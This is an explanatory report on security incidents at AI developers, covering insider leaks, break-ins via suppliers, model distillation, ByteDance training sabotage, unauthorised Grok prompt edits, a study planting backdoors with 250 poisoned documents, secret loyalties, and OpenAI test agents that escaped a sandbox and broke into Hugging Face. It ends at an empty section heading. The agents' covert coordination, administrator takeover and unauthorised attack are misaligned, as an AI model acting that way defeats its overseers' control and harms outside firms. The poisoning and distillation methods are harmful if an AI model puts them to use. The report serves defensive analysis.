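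OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations, which he allegedly recorded. Securing model weights does not protect conversations, and data loss prevention software cannot detect a recorder that never sends a file through the company's network. RAND's specialists thought that a single overheard phone call could give away an important idea. If so, three weeks of leadership meetings would offer many more chances to learn one.

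OpenAI's own staff found the recorder in a physical search of the room. They needed no tip from outside, so OpenAI did better here than Google. However, a search finds only what is in the room that day. If the recording did go on for three weeks, then earlier searches missed the device, he had removed it in time, or there were no earlier searches. Looking behind the television before each important meeting takes almost no effort and would have shortened the period considerably.

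OpenAI then put a camera in the room and waited, and so obtained footage that connects a particular person with the hiding place. This approach also had a drawback, because Alfozan remained an employee for four days after the camera filmed him. An employer that waits for evidence in this way has to limit the suspect's access without letting him notice.

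## Outsiders at OpenAI and Anthropic: break-ins, a supplier's leak and copying through the public service

Since 2023, outsiders have reached internal systems at OpenAI at least twice and at Anthropic at least once. Unlike Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan, none of them started with a badge and a staff account. In early 2023, a hacker read messages among OpenAI's employees. In 2026, two security start-ups, Hacktron AI and Cathedral Systems, got into OpenAI and Anthropic within days and then told the companies how. Attackers also obtained data about OpenAI's users in November 2025 through a breach at Mixpanel, one of OpenAI's suppliers. A competitor may not need to break in to copy a model, because it can train its own on the answers that any customer can buy.

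### The intruder OpenAI did not announce

In 2023, a hacker got into the messaging system where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's newest AI work. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not disclose the breach publicly, according to 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI's Internal AI Discussions*, which relays the New York Times. The story came out in July 2024, the same week an engineer pointed out a security flaw in the Mac version of ChatGPT. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports both.

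OpenAI stayed silent because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data, and because it believed the intruder was acting alone, without state backing. It did not tell the FBI either.

The first reason has some basis in law, since American rules on reporting breaches mostly cover personal data and rarely cover stolen research. The second is harder to accept, because a company can seldom tell from its own logs whom an intruder works for, and OpenAI did not bring in the FBI, which might have helped it find out. Stolen information can also be passed on later. Security concerns can hardly explain a silence of fifteen months, though they can justify saying nothing while a security hole is still open, because an announcement invites other attackers to look for it.

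The loss seems to have been significant. Woollacott reported it under the headline *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, although the intruder did not reach the company's core code. Reuters reported in late 2026, in an investigation carried by NDTV, that the intruder took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI replied that the hacker had reached only Slack workplace chat channels that were open to the whole company.

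That reply is less reassuring than OpenAI presumably intended. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the model's size or how it was trained. If the intruder took details about the model and saw only company-wide channels, then every employee could read details that OpenAI was withholding from the public, and an intruder needed only one working staff account to see them.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the break-in he shared it with some members of the board. His concern applies even if, as OpenAI believes, the hacker had no state behind them, because if a lone hacker could read the messages, an intelligence service probably could have too. This doesn't show that one did. Public accounts don't explain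 how the intruder got in, how long the access lasted or who noticed it.

### Hacktron: from a help forum to the code repository

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at Hacktron AI, which sells security software and services, spent part of 2026 looking for flaws at leading AI companies. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), written under their online names rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, describes a break-in that took less than 72 hours.

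On 23 July the researchers began examining OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. With the help of Anthropic's Claude models, they found that an image-processing component was missing a security fix, and early on 25 July they used this to take control of the forum. People log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a weakness in that login let the researchers take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. One employee had connected the coding assistant Codex to the company's internal code repository, so the researchers could access the repository too.

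They proved it by opening a harmless pull request (a proposal to change the code). They stopped at about 15:30 UTC, roughly ten hours after taking over the forum. OpenAI confirmed a fix that evening, about 14 hours after their first report. Until then, any customer or employee who logged in to the forum could have lost their account in the same way.

Using the AI cost less than $3,000, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Neither that figure nor the 72 hours includes the preparation. The researchers had already studied OpenAI's services and suspected that the forum's login could lead further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack* notes that people still chose the strategy and directed the work.

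Hacktron says that its researchers did not read or download any source code. Consistent with this, OpenAI reported only "limited reads" of metadata (information about private repositories, not their contents), and it cancelled the affected login sessions. The agreement makes the claim somewhat more credible, because Hacktron had an interest in making the breach look large and OpenAI in making it look small. Hacktron also said that what it could in theory have reached was "huge" and included Slack and email. It did not test this, and its actual reach would have depended on which services each employee had connected.

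OpenAI had authorised only part of the test. Its bug-bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting security holes in the systems it lists. On 1 September it paid Hacktron $6,500, but said that the payment was for the flaw on OpenAI's side and that the programme explicitly excluded the forum, which Discourse hosts. The Indian Express therefore overstates OpenAI's permission when it calls the work an authorised test.

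OpenAI had a reason for the exclusion, since a company can't easily give strangers permission to attack another firm's servers. Discourse accepts reports of flaws through its own programme. Neither programme dealt well with the connection between the two companies, through which a break-in at the forum became a break-in at OpenAI. Testers who respected the exclusion would have missed this route, while a criminal would have had no reason to avoid it.

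Other independent researchers said that OpenAI at first disregarded them, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). They had found bugs that let them view employees' internal communications, and weaknesses that would have exposed source code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. Hacktron's researchers had used the official form but had also written to friends at OpenAI, which most outsiders can't do, so the 14-hour fix may be weak evidence of how OpenAI treats an ordinary report.

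### Cathedral: from sales software to Slack

Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral Systems in 2026. Within months, it got into Anthropic. It reported its findings to Anthropic in early October, and the Washington Post published the story on October 26.

The researchers spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then turned to business programs that Anthropic, like many other companies, buys for sales and administration. AI agents searched these programs for weaknesses and took less than 12 hours to find ways in, according to Inc. Russia, citing the Post. Cathedral also informed the makers of the programs, whose names remain secret for security reasons.

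The often repeated figure of 12 hours leaves out the days of failed attempts. The researchers also changed their target and method at about the same time, so the speed can't be attributed entirely to the AI agents. Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* reports that several security specialists told The Independent this was a basic failure in a supplier's software rather than a sophisticated AI attack. Both descriptions may be right, because agents are useful to attackers partly for their ability to check a great many ordinary programs for ordinary mistakes.

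Cathedral accessed meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which employees discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which it said held contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. The company said Cathedral did not access customers' messages to Claude, Claude's answers, source code or model weights.

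The Slack messages were probably the most valuable part. Such conversations can reveal how a company trains its models even if the intruder never gets the weights, says Joshua Saxe, technology chief of Abundant Security, according to Lebanon24, citing Vox. A message about a successful experiment may contain the kind of algorithmic insight that the RAND study found hard to protect.

Cathedral took part in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, and UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* describes the work as authorised testing. Anthropic accepts that the programme invited outsiders but accuses Cathedral of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating the consequences for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal industry practice.

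Both sides had money at stake. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and to companies, and investors value it at $1.4 billion, so an alarming report is good advertising. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* mistakenly gives that figure as Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic had filed to sell its shares to the public hours before the story appeared, so it had a financial reason to call the damage limited. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would work with Cathedral on its own security, as The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports.

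An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. The reasoning is sound but limited, and the administration is also Cathedral's customer. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, looked at the findings for the Post, and his assessment is more reliable. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better. He added that connecting such software safely is a serious problem for every company.

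Anthropic did better than OpenAI in one respect, because its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it. Hacktron's timeline shows no sign that OpenAI noticed anything before the researchers wrote in. Anthropic says it cut off the access the same day, disconnected the affected services, and restored them only after their makers confirmed the repairs. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses, and informed federal officials. Infobae objects that Cathedral still had time to read salaries and transcripts. That criticism is fair, because detecting an intruder who has already started reading can only reduce the loss.

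### When the supplier already has the data

In Cathedral's case, the suppliers' software was a route into Anthropic. Attackers could get data about OpenAI's users from Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use websites and apps, without getting into OpenAI's systems, because Mixpanel had its own copy.

The breach took place in November 2025 and affected thousands of users. Jon Woodard of California sued OpenAI and Mixpanel on 1 December and asked the court to let him represent the others affected. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025), his complaint says that hackers obtained users' names, email addresses, locations, user IDs, browser and operating system details, and the websites they had come from.

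A fraudster could use the data listed in the complaint to write to people by name, pretend to be OpenAI and ask them to log in on a fake page, even though the list includes no passwords or conversations with ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's customers are companies, so one successful message could harm an employer far more than the employee who answered it.

Woodard argues that both companies had a duty to protect the information, partly under an implied contract with users. He wants damages and a court order requiring better security. No court has yet tested these claims, but they raise a reasonable question about responsibility, because users deal with OpenAI and cannot choose which firms it sends their data to.

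OpenAI can't patch Mixpanel's machines, but it can decide what data to send to Mixpanel. An analytics company can count how many people open a page without knowing their names or email addresses, and if it never receives those details, nobody can steal them from it. This applies least privilege to a supplier, and it takes less work than inspecting every supplier's security.

A supplier may also have access to the models themselves. In 2026 unauthorised people used Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had released only to selected users. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, calls the way in a "side door" and describes outside providers' tools as a weakness that Anthropic's own model could not fix. People who get in this way can use the model only until Anthropic ends their access, whereas a thief with a copy of the weights could use it indefinitely.

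### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), and it requires no break-in. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation becomes a security problem when the teacher belongs to a competitor who has not agreed to it.

A company that wants to copy an ability through the public service could proceed as follows:

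1. It collects a large number of questions in the field it cares about, such as programming tasks or mathematical problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher through ordinary accounts and saves the answers, together with any reasoning that the teacher displays.
3. It removes bad answers. A program can run the code to see whether it works, or compare a mathematical result with a known solution.
4. It trains the student to produce the saved answers when given the same questions.

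The last step is ordinary training on text. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If x is a question and y₁, y₂, … yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training programme adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce the sum

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Each term is smaller the higher the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. After training on many of the teacher's answers, the student tends to respond as the teacher would, including to similar new questions.

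A developer that owns both models can train the student more effectively. It can give the student the probabilities that the teacher assigned to all the possible tokens, including the alternatives that scored nearly as high. A customer usually sees only the words in the teacher's answer, so its student learns less from each answer and needs more of them. The developer can also have the student write several answers, use the teacher to score them, and reward the student for the better ones.

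Distillation copies a teacher model's behaviour. It works well for style, the form of a good answer and methods the teacher spells out, such as the steps of a calculation. It does not reproduce the teacher's weights, and the single component that researchers recovered from OpenAI's models is far from a complete copy. The teacher's answers also don't reveal how the developer trained it or built its data centres. The student model may pick up the teacher's errors, and a small student may lack the capacity to learn everything it is shown.

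Distillation can't replace the rest of a developer's work because it supplies too little text. A million answers of a thousand words each come to a billion words, whereas developers train the largest language models on trillions. A company therefore needs a capable model of its own before it can make much use of the answers. Distillation then saves it the work of finding out what good answers look like and the expense of having experts write them. This can be very valuable, because a few well-chosen examples may improve a trained model more than a much larger amount of ordinary text.

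Anthropic said in 2026 that DeepSeek had used Claude to improve its own models. Lebanon24 points out that this is not a direct break-in, though it shows how much a competitor may gain from American research.

Anthropic can see which accounts send unusually many questions, what they ask and how they pay, but not what happens to the answers afterwards. It has to infer that the answers were used for training from the pattern of the questions and the identity of the customer. A resemblance between two models proves little by itself, because the internet is full of text written by AI, and a developer may train on it without knowing. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and benefits if people attribute a rival's progress to copying. Even if the accusation is correct, it doesn't show how much Claude's answers contributed to DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek has published its own methods for training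 models cheaply, which don't depend on Claude.

Copying can continue even when controls on the weights work perfectly, because the customer never accesses the weights. The developer's servers use them to produce the answers that the customer has paid for.

The remaining defences are part of the service itself. A developer can limit how many questions an account may ask, but a determined copier can open more accounts or buy the answers from someone else. It can check customers' identities and look for groups of accounts that systematically send similar questions, although a software company testing a product may produce much the same pattern. It can also hide the model's reasoning and show only the result, which denies copiers some of the best training material but makes the answer harder for honest users to check. These measures can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a developer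 that sells access probably can't prevent it.

### How much one stolen account can open

An outsider who breaks in usually ends up with an insider's access. Hacktron's researchers acted through employees' accounts, and the 2023 hacker read what any employee could have read. After that, the company's internal limits matter more than the barrier the intruder has already passed. Distillation is an exception among outside attacks, because the copier remains a customer throughout.

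At OpenAI those limits were loose for years. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository shared by many projects. The company says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor critical details of the models.

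A monorepo lets engineers and AI coding assistants see how the parts of a system fit together and change several of them at once. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that a monorepo does not isolate projects from one another the way separate repositories do. The size and disorder of OpenAI's monorepo may once have protected it, because an intruder would have needed weeks to find anything, but an AI agent can now search it in far less time.

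Plumb recommends distinguishing between what an account can read and what it can change or merge (make part of the shared code). Hacktron's pull request, for example, was only a proposal, and many companies apply two-party authorisation to changes in their code. That rule hinders an intruder who wants to plant a flaw but does not hinder theft, which requires only permission to read.

Tighter limits on reading internal material make it harder for researchers to learn from each other. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve the open discussion that researchers know from universities, because it attracts staff and helps ideas spread. A researcher who can't see a neighbouring team's results may repeat its failed experiments. The companies can reduce this problem by first restricting material that few people need, such as details of unreleased models and the terms of business deals, and by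 limiting each coding assistant to the repository it is working on.

Infobae describes every AI laboratory as two companies, one that builds models behind strict security and another that pays salaries and sells licences using ordinary business software. It says that the attacks of 2026 came in through the second and did not get past the defences of the first. This usefully describes where companies concentrate their effort, but it gives the inner defences too much credit. Hacktron reached the code repository and chose to stop there. Nobody has reported that either start-up tried to take model weights, so their failure to obtain any is weak evidence that the weights were safe.

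An intruder and a dishonest employee differ mainly in how long they can stay. OpenAI closed Hacktron's route about 14 hours after the first report, and Anthropic shut Cathedral out on the day it noticed. Ding still had his access nineteen months after his first upload, because Google had no reason to think the wrong person was using the account. In both cases, how much they can take depends on how much an ordinary employee's account can access.

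## ByteDance, xAI and poisoned documents: changing a model from inside and from outside

Someone who can change a developer's systems can do harm without stealing anything. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of a model, and later sued him. Elon Musk's company xAI said twice in 2025 that unauthorised changes to its chatbot Grok's instructions had altered the chatbot's answers. Outsiders may also be able to change a model by publishing documents that a developer later collects as training data. In October 2025 researchers reported that 250 such documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size they tested.

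### ByteDance's case against an intern

Tian Keyu was a doctoral student interning in ByteDance's commercial technology team. In an internal memo of 5 November 2024, the company accused him of altering code that June and July to disrupt a research project's training runs (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). The company said he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources, which in an AI team probably means computing power.

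ByteDance has described the method only as tampering with code. An anonymous text on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, gives far more detail. The text, relayed by the blogger aritang, accuses Tian of altering the source code of PyTorch, stopping experiments at random, and inserting malicious code that he adapted as his colleagues tried to find the fault. Lv's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* mentions another online rumour, involving malicious software and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Both versions remain unproven.

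It is also unclear how his colleagues found out. If the anonymous account is right, they spent some time looking for an ordinary fault before they suspected a person. Training runs often crash because of a broken chip or a programming mistake, so a saboteur who causes occasional failures is hard to notice. Subtle changes could harm a team more than crashes, because a researcher who doesn't know that someone has altered the code may conclude that a good idea doesn't work and drop it.

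The story became public through Chinese social media in October 2024. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern but said the claim that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars was exaggerated, according to TechNode (2024). Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, gives the rumoured loss as tens of millions. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, states a figure of $10 million as fact. ByteDance also said that the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models, as Futurism's *The intern involved maliciously interfered with the model training tasks* reports. That is hard to reconcile with The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), which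 describes an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models.

In the lawsuit ByteDance demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. That is about a tenth of the $10 million in the headline, which fits the company's denial, although an employer may also claim less than it lost from an intern who could never pay. ByteDance had reason to describe the damage differently in October, when it wanted to reassure customers, than in court, where it has to show a loss.

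Chinese companies often sue employees, but The Star notes that suing an intern for so much money is unusual. Chen says ByteDance sued because Tian had repeatedly denied any wrongdoing, even after the company reported him to two anti-fraud associations and his university. EyeShenzhen (2024) cites a source who said Tian had failed to understand how serious the incident was. These explanations differ, because a person can admit an act and still dispute that it was serious. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case in November 2024. No ruling or settlement has received wide coverage.

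Meanwhile, Tian was first author of a paper on image generation that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an open letter, accuses him of serious misconduct and urges the research community to reconsider the award, but concedes that the paper is technically sound. His research record may help explain why a team would trust an intern with its code. An industry insider told EyeShenzhen that the incident had exposed a fatal flaw in ByteDance's security controls.

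### Grok's standing instructions

Grok replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Like other chatbots, it has a system prompt, instructions that the company places before every conversation. Editing the prompt requires no training and doesn't change the weights. An edit takes effect immediately in every conversation, and the company can reverse it just as quickly.

According to the xAI statement quoted by Neowin, someone changed the prompt of the Grok version that runs on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then brought up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. xAI said that the new text had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which "violated xAI's internal policies and core values" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). The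 company published this explanation on the evening of 15 May in California, though some reports date it 16 May because of the time difference.

xAI already had a review process for changes to the prompt, and said that whoever made this one had circumvented it. It reversed the change and announced three measures, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* and IT-Online describe:

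- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- Additional checks would prevent employees from changing the prompt without a review.
- A team would watch around the clock for problems in Grok's answers that automated systems had missed.

Neowin called the publication a first for a leading AI company, but Anthropic had begun publishing Claude's system prompts in 2024.

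The explanation may be true, but it leaves a lot out. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources (The Decoder, 2025). That incident should have made it clear that a written rule about reviews was not enough. xAI knew to within minutes when the May change was made, so it could probably also see whose account had made it, but it did not disclose who was responsible. An "unauthorised" change could come from an employee who defies the management or from a senior person who skips the procedure. Readers have reason to ask which it was, because Musk has publicly alleged that white South Africans face persecution, though no public evidence connects him with the change.

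Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI did not at first say whether the same change was responsible, but later said it was. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously have that effect, so either the change was broader than xAI's statement suggests or Grok's answer had another cause.

Publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub helps less than it seems to, because readers can't check that Grok is running the same text. An employee who bypasses the review could change the running prompt without changing the published copy.

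### Planting a trigger with 250 documents

Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the public web, which anyone can add to. An attacker can use this to try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text. If that were 0.1 percent, a model trained on 260 billion tokens would require 260 million tokens of poisoned text. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more.

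Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran every combination three times.

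Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens, which read as gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

To measure this, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity expresses how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens y₁, …, yₙ it is

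PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given those before it. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. The team judged that a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one. If the attack had required the assumed 0.1 percent of the training text, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

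Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor, whose trigger made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on various mixtures of clean and poisoned text. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training text. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger did not activate the backdoor.

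They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught a finished model to answer harmful requests when the trigger followed the request. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

This is plausibly because clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the additional clean text.

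In the experiments, the team placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data. A real attacker would need a developer to collect the planted pages and its filters to keep them, and pages of gibberish would be easy to filter out. But 250 documents is a small number to get through. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27 percent of one widely used training dataset.

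The models were also small. A leading model trained on 10 trillion tokens would use almost 40 times as much text as the most used in the study. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant over a twentyfold range of model sizes, so it is unlikely to suddenly become proportional to size in larger models, but this doesn't prove that 250 documents would be enough for a leading commercial model.

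Two further gaps matter more. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and nobody knows how many documents it would take to teach a complicated one, such as inserting a security flaw into code for one customer. The study also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survive the later stages that turn a model into a commercial assistant. When the team continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

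### Access, precision and traces

An insider and an outsider can both change how a model behaves, but they face different difficulties.

| | Altering training code (ByteDance) | Altering standing instructions (Grok) | Planting documents (Souly and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | A staff or intern account that can change the code | Permission to edit the prompt, or a way around the review | A website, or pages that anyone can edit |
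| **Precision** | High for someone who knows the project | A clear aim, but Grok raised the topic in unrelated conversations | High for a simple trigger, but the attacker can't choose which models learn it |
| **Traces** | Logins and the history of the code | A dated change, usually tied to an account | The documents, whose author may be anonymous |
| **Discovery** | Failures show up soon but look like ordinary faults | Within about a day, because the public saw the answers | Perhaps never, unless someone uses the trigger |

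The insider's main advantage is feedback. An intern in the team can see whether the sabotage worked and adjust it. An outsider who plants poisoned documents may wait months for a developer to train and release a model, and then has to try the trigger to find out whether the poisoning worked. Those attempts can expose the attacker if the developer logs customers' questions.

An outsider has the advantage of anonymity. ByteDance could dismiss and sue Tian because he worked there. A developer that finds 250 strange web pages in its training data can delete them but may never learn who wrote them.

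Contractors who write examples for fine-tuning fall between insiders and outsiders. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate a contracting firm, but that researchers have studied this route less. The route would appeal to an attacker because fine-tuning comes late, so less clean training follows that could weaken the backdoor.

### Controls that protect integrity

A saboteur, unlike a thief, has to change something, so the most direct defence is two-party authorisation of every change. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) lists approval by several people among the measures a developer should report to regulators. The rule has to cover everything that shapes the model, including prompts, training data and the programs that score its answers. It also has to be enforced technically. If xAI's servers had blocked any prompt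 that lacked a second person's approval, anyone circumventing the review would have had to break into those servers or deceive a colleague.

Research teams resist mandatory approval of changes more than product teams do, with some justification. A researcher may change an experiment many times a day, and waiting for approval each time would slow the work badly. A reasonable compromise is to let people change their own experiments freely, but require a second person's approval for changes to colleagues' experiments or to shared components such as PyTorch. If the anonymous account of the ByteDance case is accurate, that rule would have hindered most of the actions it describes.

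**Signed records** show what went into a model. For each data file and each version of the code, a program computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one letter of the file changes. The person or system responsible for the file then signs the list of hashes with a secret cryptographic key. Before training starts, another program recomputes the hashes and stops the run if any differ from the signed list. This check would expose a secretly modified copy of PyTorch within seconds. It would also let xAI prove, at least to an outside auditor with access to its servers, that Grok runs the published prompt.

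A signature can't show that a file was harmless when it was signed. If a developer collects and signs a poisoned web page, the signed data is still poisoned. The record is still useful if someone discovers the poisoning later, because it identifies every model trained on that page.

Filtering removes some poisoned documents before training, but it works best on text that looks wrong, such as gibberish, so a careful attacker would write fluent documents. Souly and colleagues also cite research in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training text, so searching the data for that response would have found nothing.

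Tests before release are good at catching crude changes. xAI could have asked Grok a few hundred ordinary questions after each change to the prompt, and would have quickly noticed answers about South Africa to unrelated questions. A hidden trigger is much harder to find, because the tester has to guess it. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 200,000³, or 8 × 10¹⁵, possible triggers of just three tokens. Trying a million a second would take about 250 years.

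Testers therefore also look for signs of a backdoor inside the model, and they need to know how well their methods work. Delaney and colleagues describe one test, used by Anthropic, in which the company deliberately trains models to commit sabotage or deceive and checks whether its monitoring catches them. The results are most informative about the kinds of misbehaviour that the company thought to build in.

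### Secret loyalties

Some researchers fear someone giving a model a secret loyalty more than they fear theft. Such a model would work normally for almost everyone, but when an opportunity arose it would favour the person, company or government that had tampered with it. For example, it might leave a weakness in a particular customer's code or give slanted advice to a particular country's officials.

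Unlike a thief, a saboteur doesn't have to find computers to run the model on, because the owner keeps paying to run it and customers keep trusting it with their code and documents. A sabotaged model could also influence later models, because developers use their models to write training data, review code and judge the answers of other models. Delaney and colleagues warn that such sabotage could compound over time and may be hard to detect.

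Researchers have so far demonstrated only parts of such an attack. Souly and colleagues showed that a small number of documents can plant a simple trigger, but they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The trigger in Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment survived safety training, more often in larger models, but the researchers had added it after pretraining. Teaching a model a hidden loyalty would be harder than teaching it to produce gibberish, because the model would have to recognise when the party it secretly served stood to gain and behave normally the rest of the time.

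An insider would have an easier task than an outsider. Somebody who controls the final stage of training can add the loyalty after the safety training, which might otherwise remove it, and can test the result before release. Staff who can alter a model late in its development therefore deserve closer supervision than the size of their team might suggest.

There is no publicly confirmed case of a secret loyalty in a commercial model. This is only slightly reassuring, because a successful one would show no symptoms. The Grok change of May 2025 came closest to steering a widely used model for political ends, and people noticed it because the instruction affected conversations unrelated to its subject, South Africa. An instruction that affected only questions about that subject might have lasted much longer.

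Customers can do little to check for themselves. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report their defences against insiders to regulators confidentially, because a public description could show a malicious employee how to evade them. The advice is sensible, but the public then has to rely on regulators being able to judge what they receive.

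## Hugging Face: an attack by OpenAI's own test agents

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. The agents were insiders at OpenAI, because they ran on its computers and started from access it had given them, but they were outsiders to Hugging Face, using other people's passwords. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May, but Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

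### Warnings from May to July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent is told of a weakness in a piece of software and has to use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wants to know the most a model can do, so it runs the test without the safeguards that would make the model refuse. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents could still reach a shared service that supplied them with software packages, and OpenAI had given every agent the same password for it.

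The first signs appeared while OpenAI was training the models:

- **12 May:** An agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.
- **26 May:** Agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
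- **27 June:** A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **4 and 5 July:** The agents' activity overloaded the service until it failed. Investigators found that agents had obtained administrator rights, and OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages.

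OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

OpenAI's monitoring had therefore worked at least once, and its staff had recognised what the agents were doing. They then made a bad decision, much as Google's investigator closed the case on Linwei Ding although the evidence was already in the company's logs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". One plausible reason is that hacking alerts are easy to dismiss when they come from a hacking test.

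### Five days in July

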